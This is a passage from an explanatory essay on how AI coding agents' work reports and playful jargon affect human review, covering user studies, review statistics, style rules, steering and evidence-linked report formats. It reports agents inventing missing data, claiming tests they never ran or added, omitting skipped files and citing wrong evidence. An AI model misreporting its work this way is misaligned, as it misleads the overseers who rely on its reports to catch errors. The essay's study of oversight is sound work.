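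Another task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of those, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket, so it made up an estimate. Three people noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

The second study compared shorter displays of finished jobs. People recognized 39% of the wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A fluent account of sensible steps in a pull request could reassure a reviewer in the same way, even if the agent did some of those steps badly.

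For the third study, the researchers built an interface around the list of requirements and assumptions, with a green check mark beside each requirement that the agent had apparently met and links to the relevant parts of the trace. Each display got 48 judgments, half of them on wrong answers:

| | Original trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
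| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The second row isn't in the paper, but it follows from the averages Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report. People caught the same number of wrong answers as before, somewhat faster, and were considerably more confident in the ones they missed. The check marks may have contributed to this, because the interface showed one whenever the agent reported that it had met a requirement, even if the report was wrong.

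With only 12 people, a moderate improvement or a slight decline in accuracy would also fit the data. Participants could also redo the task in a browser, which may have reduced any difference between the two displays. None of the displays used playful language, so the study doesn't directly test metaphors like "gremlins". It does count against the assumption that a clearer presentation will by itself make overseers better at finding errors.

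### How far the diff protects a reviewer

Reading the diff largely makes up for an unclear summary when the change is small and the reviewer has time to read it. Someone who sees "Evicted the retry gremlin!" above a dozen changed lines in `client.py` can find the limit of five attempts and the new error in a minute or two. The metaphor wastes that time and perhaps some of the reviewer's patience. The diff is even better protection against a summary that describes tests the agent never added, because the reviewer can see that the test file is missing.

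But the diff can't show everything a good report would. It doesn't show that the agent never checked whether `nightly_sync.py` handles the new error. A careful reviewer might think to ask about that, but a reviewer who doesn't know the program exists probably won't. Many projects run the tests automatically on every pull request, so the reviewer gets a result that doesn't depend on the agent's account. That helps the reviewer check a claim like "the suite vouches for it", though the silent defects in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues also passed the automated checks.

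The description of a large change influences where reviewers look. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) cites research in which 44.6% of reviewers didn't follow the alphabetical order of the files, often starting instead with large diffs, tests, or files related to the description. Reviewers can find the right file from a description that names `fetch_invoice`, but not from one about a gremlin. A description that omits a change to the payment code may lead them away from it. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 158 people explained why AI-written changes are harder to approve, and 42 of them mentioned the size or number of the changes.

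Lack of time has a similar effect. Watanabe and colleagues found that Codex's pull requests reached a final decision in a median of 0.02 hours, or little more than a minute, which is too short to compare a description with a substantial diff. Some developers presumably read the code before letting Codex open the request, so the speed doesn't prove that nobody checked it. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed, who were experienced and worked at well-resourced companies, aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight.

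The diff offers no protection if nobody opens it. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 pull requests by agents. Other AI agents were the only reviewers of another 23%, and people took part in reviewing the remaining 16%. In projects where the researchers could compare agents' pull requests with those written by humans, people took part in reviewing similar shares of each, about 30% and 31%. But about a quarter of people's comments on the agents' requests were instructions to an agent, such as an order to fix something, compared with fewer than 2% on requests from humans.

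No human review was recorded for 84% of these changes, but the share that no person read is probably lower, because a developer can read a diff carefully without leaving a comment. If nobody reads a change, a clearer description won't help anyone catch a mistake before the merge. It may still help someone who has to diagnose a problem months later.

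## What rules, training and evidence links can fix

A work report can be inadequate for an overseer because of unclear wording, misplaced confidence, or false or missing content. Most of the remedies people have tried address only the wording. They range from a line any user can add to a prompt to changes in how a company trains its models, and some affect the agent's work as well as its prose.

### Rules in prompts and project files

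The easiest remedy is to tell the agent how to write. Claude Code users can put style rules in a file called CLAUDE.md, which a team keeps with its code and the agent reads at the start of each session. They can also write an output style, which changes the system prompt. mcp.directory's *Stop Claude from inventing jargon*, a guide based on a long Reddit discussion from July 2026, reports that the most popular suggestion was to use an output style, because the model receives it before CLAUDE.md. The user who suggested it wrote only that it "seems to help". The discussion drew 376 comments on the first day, even though, as the same user pointed out, Claude Code's default instructions already discourage shorthand.

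The guide is most useful where it describes what went wrong. When the team banned "blast radius" (how much a failure would affect), Claude wrote "impact surface" instead. When they then told Claude to "write simply", it began explaining to software developers what an API is. They had more success telling Claude to define any unfamiliar term at first use, and having it list the unclear phrases in its draft before rewriting it. These findings are one team's impressions and aren't based on counts.

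Some users enforce their rules with software. One found Claude abbreviating `initialVerification` to "IV" throughout a program and set up an automatic check that rejects code containing such terms. Claude Code can also have another model review each final message and send it back for rewriting, up to eight times in a row. This adds time and expense to every message, and the reviewing model checks only the wording.

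Anthropic has also published a style instruction, which DAIR.AI Academy's *Write better with Claude Fable 5.1* reproduces. It tells the model to avoid "mannered prose", such as "a dial worth turning" for a parameter worth varying, and ends, "When a literal phrase is available, use it." One of Anthropic's reasons, which Dijkstra also gave, is that metaphors bring connotations the writer can't control. Unlike OpenAI's rule about creatures, this instruction would also cover other metaphors, such as a cache with a hangover.

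Rules about an agent's prose can make its code worse, as Anthropic found in April 2026. Users had complained for weeks that Claude Code was getting worse, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes. One was an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100, unless the task required more detail. Another reduced how much the model reasoned by default, and the third contained a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions.

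Anthropic had tested the length limits for several weeks without seeing any loss, and released them on April 16. It later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the limits on April 20.

A 3% drop on one test is small, and Anthropic attributes it to the limits only in combination with other prompt changes. The limits were on length, so the drop is not evidence that banning the word "gremlin" would make an agent worse at programming. But Anthropic writes that Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it "smarter on hard problems", so text that tires an overseer may help the agent work. It would make sense to restrict only the final report, though Anthropic gives no separate result for that limit.

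A length limit on the final report could also lead an agent to drop the sentences about what it hadn't checked, since that is an easy way to save space. The literal report on the billing repair is 68 words long and would have fit, but a report on three such repairs would not.

A style rule can have less obvious side effects. According to mcp.directory, a custom output style removes Claude Code's usual instructions about limiting and verifying its work unless the user turns on a setting to keep them. Someone who wanted plainer prose could get an agent that checks its work less. Rules also go out of date. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* advises users to retest a technique measured on one model before using it on another, and Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* has a section on reviewing instructions written for earlier models.

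Prompts can ask for content as well as style. Fable 5.1 sometimes ended a long job with a message that covered only the last step. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* suggests asking for a recap of what the agent found, what it did and what comes next, complete enough for someone who reads only the last message. That list doesn't explicitly include what the agent left unchecked. Asking for this may not be enough, since Smyth and colleagues found agents that didn't mention the files they had skipped.

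### Translating the report afterwards

Another remedy is to rewrite the agent's report without changing the agent. Deng's Claudish translator does this with a small neural network that Deng's research group generates from a plain-English description of the task. The translator also includes a dictionary of common expressions. Deng told the University of Waterloo that it was meant to make the style easier to notice, which is a more modest aim than giving overseers a reliable account of the work.

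A dictionary is enough to translate terms with a settled meaning, such as "byte-identical", but not vaguer phrases. A translator that sees only the invented Claudish report on the billing repair has to choose one of the two meanings of "live path untouched", keep the ambiguity or mark the phrase as unclear. Choosing a meaning produces the most readable sentence, but that sentence may be false.

Human editors do this too. In an example from DAIR.AI Academy, a message about a budgeting app contains the phrase "give your budget a clearer runway". The edited version says that automatic imports "can save you time". They probably can, but the original doesn't mention time. The metaphor didn't contain a specific benefit, so the editor added a plausible one.

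The danger is greater when the phrase concerns evidence. Suppose an agent writes "the suite vouches for it" without having run any tests, and the translator turns this into "all tests pass". The overseer then reads a specific false claim instead of a vague one, which could easily increase their misplaced confidence in the work.

A translator with access to the log could avoid some of these mistakes. Xu and colleagues found that reports became more informative when a model with the full record rewrote them, but that model went beyond translating and wrote a second report, which someone would also have to check. The simplest precaution is to show the original beside the translation, although readers who wanted a translation to save time may not compare the two.

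### Retraining the model

A company can also train the habit out of the model, which spares every user from writing rules. Anthropic appears to have made progress with Opus 5.5. *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 as writing more clearly than the previous generation. *Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5.5 packs more brains for fewer bucks* (Oberoi, 2026) quotes an engineer at the financial company Ramp who wrote that Opus 5.5 "writes like a good colleague, and follows our writing rules". Anthropic chose which testers to quote, so this is weaker evidence than the drop in hard constructions that Clark and colleagues measured.

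The marketing agency Graphite compared articles by ten models with human articles from before ChatGPT on 9,974 matching topics. One measure, word-distribution divergence, compares how often each word appears in two collections of text, and a lower score means more similar word use. *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Opus 5 scored 0.064 and Opus 5.5 scored 0.052, which is 19% lower.

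This measures resemblance, not clarity. It ignores the order of the words, so if someone shuffled every word in the human articles, the resulting gibberish would get a perfect score of zero. The measure also fails to track metaphor. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a divergence of 0.109, about twice that of Opus 5.5, but scored lower for mannered prose:

| Writer | Divergence from human word use | Mannered prose (0 to 100) |
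|---|---|---|
| Human articles | 0 by definition | 6.65 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.064 | 16.75 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.052 | 10.57 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.109 | 7.91 |

The last column is more relevant to playful metaphor. According to Graphite's *AI Tells* (2026), Claude Opus 5 assigned the scores, which are averages over 1,000 topics. They are therefore only one model's ratings, and that model's own prose is the most mannered in the table. Still, a fall of 37% is large, and it matches the testers' impressions. All the texts were articles, so nobody knows whether work reports improved as much.

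Other habits persisted or grew. Graphite counted 2,548 words, phrases and patterns that Opus 5.5 used at least twice as often as people did, only 4% fewer than for Opus 5. Opus 5.5 wrote "this matters" 116 times as often as the human writers. Overseers learn nothing from a phrase like that, but they are unlikely to mistake it for a diagnosis.

Shorter sentences may also come with longer replies. 杨 (2026), in *AI 写作特征减少*, reports figures from Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. The average sentence length fell from 12.14 words with Opus 5 to 10.03 with Opus 5.5, while the average reply grew from 453 words to 481, or from roughly 37 sentences to 48. An overseer therefore has more to read, though the extra length may be worthwhile if each sentence is easier to read.

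None of these figures measures whether the model's claims are true. A company could train for that separately, for instance by penalizing claims that a detector like FaithDetector flags as unfaithful. But a phrase too vague to count as a claim would escape the penalty, so a model trained on that penalty alone could learn to write "the gremlin has moved out" again.

### Steering metaphor inside the model

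Researchers have also tried to change how metaphorical a model's writing is without retraining the model. As a model processes text, it computes lists of numbers called activations. In *The Geometry of Metaphor*, Li, Andersen and Lewis (2026) looked for a pattern in these numbers that separates metaphorical sentences from literal ones. They tested seven open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

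One of their two methods averages the activations for each kind of sentence and adds the difference while the model is writing:

new activations = old activations + α × (metaphorical average − literal average)

The number α sets the strength of the push, and reversing the subtraction pushes toward literal language. The other method replaces only a small part of the activations, and the researchers first trained a program to locate that part.

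In the writing test, the models explained an adjective in a short sentence. Llama 3.1 8B explained "icy" in a sentence about pavement as "extremely cold and slippery", but as "extremely cold and unfriendly" after it was steered toward metaphor.

At the strength that worked best on average, steering toward metaphor succeeded in 12% to 52% of cases, depending on the model and method. Steering toward literal language succeeded in only 3% to 28%. A language model judged the answers, and one of the researchers checked 100 of its judgments and agreed with 79.

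Overseers want to steer toward literal language, but steering worked worse in that direction. A more basic problem is that steering in this test changed what the model took a word to mean, whereas overseers want the same fact in different words. A literal reading of "warm welcome" would give the welcome a temperature, while a helpful rewrite would call it friendly. If steering can make a model interpret pavement as unfriendly, it might also change the facts in a work report.

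Li and colleagues' method is promising for studying metaphor but, for now, poorly suited to editing reports. They used short sentences built from templates, and they acknowledge that more natural writing might behave differently. The method also requires access to the model's internal numbers, so Anthropic and OpenAI could try it on their own models, but their customers can't.

### What aircraft manuals do

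The aerospace industry has dealt with unclear technical English for decades, because mechanics all over the world work from English manuals and many speak English as a second language. Its standard, Simplified Technical English, restricts words and grammar. The dictionary generally gives each approved word one meaning and one part of speech. "Follow", for example, means "come after", not "obey". Writers may add technical names, so a function name like `fetch_invoice` would be acceptable.

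The grammar rules limit sentences to 20 words in instructions and 25 in descriptions. Writers may not stack more than three nouns or drop words to shorten a sentence. These rules would remove much of what makes Claudish dense. "Suite green, live path untouched" breaks the rule about dropped words, and "vouches" isn't an approved verb.

Experiments in the 1990s found that the standard helped, mainly with difficult text. In *The Comprehensibility of Simplified English in Procedures* (1995), Shubert and colleagues gave readers maintenance procedures in simplified and ordinary versions. Simplification improved comprehension of the more complex procedure. Chervak, Drury and Ouellette's *Field Evaluation of Simplified English for Aircraft Workcards* (1996) tested working mechanics and found the largest benefits for the hardest job cards and for non-native English speakers.

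These results are encouraging for developers who read agents' reports in a second language. But the simplified versions changed many features at once, so the experiments can't show how much a ban on unusual verbs contributes. The experiments also tested instructions that mechanics read to do a job, so the results may not apply to reports that overseers read to check whether someone else has done one.

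Controlled language can't help much when the writer has little to report. "I made the retry code better and made sure that it operates correctly" is short, active and grammatical, but it leaves out as much as the sentence about the evicted gremlin. The standard also takes effort to adopt, because a software team would have to agree on a long list of its own terms, including old metaphors such as "thread" and "hang".

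### Linking claims to evidence

Evidence links address false content more directly than any rule about words. Each claim in the report would link to the command, test result or part of the diff that supports it. If the agent writes "all 14 tests pass", the overseer can click on the sentence and see the test run. An agent that never ran the tests would have no test run to link to.

The harness should create the evidence links, since it keeps the log. An agent that can write a false sentence can also cite the wrong log entry, like the agents Yang and colleagues found misattributing evidence. The harness can also compare times. If the agent edited `client.py` after the last test run, the harness can mark the test result as out of date without interpreting the report.

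An agent can link to real evidence that supports less than it claims. The agent that wrote "All clean" could have linked to real output from the checking program. An overseer would have to open the link and notice that the output didn't support the claim. Many won't, and the links themselves may reassure them, as the check marks may have done in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues.

Links are also poor at revealing omissions, because a sentence the agent never wrote has no link. The harness could reveal some omissions by listing the files under review that the agent never opened or the tests it never ran, but it couldn't detect a risk that the agent thought of and didn't mention.

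The main drawback of evidence links is that the team has to keep the evidence. Claude Code deletes session files after 30 days by default, so a link in a year-old pull request would no longer work unless the team had saved the log. Logs can contain passwords and customers' data, so saving only the linked entries would be a reasonable compromise.

### A short report with three fixed fields

Links are most useful when the report has an obvious place for the claims. A team could require three fields, for what changed, what evidence there is and what remains unknown, and let the agent write as it likes everywhere else. The billing repair might then look like this:

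> I evicted the retry gremlin! It was gnawing on the same dead request all night.
>
> Change: `fetch_invoice` in `billing/client.py` now makes at most five attempts, waits 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds between them, and then raises `InvoiceTimeout`. (Link to the diff)
>
> Evidence: I ran `tests/test_client.py` after the last edit. All 14 tests passed, including a new one with a simulated server that never responds. (Link to the test run)
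>
> Unknowns: I did not test against the live server or check whether `nightly_sync.py` handles `InvoiceTimeout`.

The gremlin metaphor is now harmless, because the owner of the billing program can skip the first paragraph without missing any information and no longer has to guess what the agent "evicted". Other phrases are harmless only if the fields contain the right facts, and some are misleading regardless of what the fields contain.

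| Playful phrase outside the fields | Do the fields make it harmless? |
|---|---|
| "Evicted the retry gremlin!" | Yes. "Change" gives the function and the new limit. |
| "The suite vouches for it." | Yes. "Evidence" gives the tests and their result. |
| "Now it gives up with dignity." | Yes. "Change" names the error. |
| "The effect is hanging by a thread." | Yes, if "Evidence" gives the estimate and its interval. |
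| "A little gremlin eats the odd invoice." | Only if a field says that the program permanently deletes invoices. |
| "Sleep easy, the invoices are safe." | No. It contradicts "Unknowns". |

The last phrase is a claim about the result, and a reader in a hurry might remember it instead of the unchecked `nightly_sync.py`. The team would therefore need a rule that the free text may not add new claims or contradict those in the fields. The fields should be literal. "There may be another gremlin in `nightly_sync.py`" doesn't belong under "Unknowns", because it could mean either that the agent saw signs of a fault or that it never looked.

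This form helps with all three faults. It deals well with unclear wording, and it helps with confidence by giving doubts a regular place, where a plain "I am not sure" is hard to overlook. Its effect on missing content depends on how honestly and thoroughly the agent fills in "Unknowns". An agent can write "None", and after twenty such reports a reviewer may stop checking that section. But "None" is a definite statement, so the harness can flag it as false if the agent skipped part of a review.

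The fields take up space, and a spelling correction doesn't need them. Gong and colleagues found that agents sometimes leave template text in pull requests, and a required form could encourage more of it. Nobody has tested this form on overseers. A team could easily run a trial by adding the fields to its prompt for a month and comparing how often reviewers asked questions that the report should have answered.

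### Where playfulness does no harm

There is little reason to remove playful language where nobody has to check anything. A status line such as "Moonwalking" can't misreport the work. The same is mostly true of a conversation about project names or a joke between two commands. People who spend all day with an agent may reasonably want it to be good company. One commenter in the Reddit discussion wrote, "I do enjoy 'blast radius'", and OpenAI gave Codex users a way to bring back the goblins.

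Personality can help make writing clear. According to mcp.directory, one user asks Claude to write like a mixture of Simple English Wikipedia, the children's television presenter Mr Rogers and Ernest Hemingway, and loves the result. All three are plain but lively. A ban on liveliness would rule out that approach and might leave the user with vague phrases such as "improved robustness".

Playfulness is hard to confine to the settings where it is wanted. OpenAI rewarded it under one prompt, and the model began mentioning goblins under others, so a company that trains a model to be amusing in conversation may find the same jokes in the model's work reports. This is a reason to test reports separately and to put the facts in fields where a stray joke would be easy to spot.
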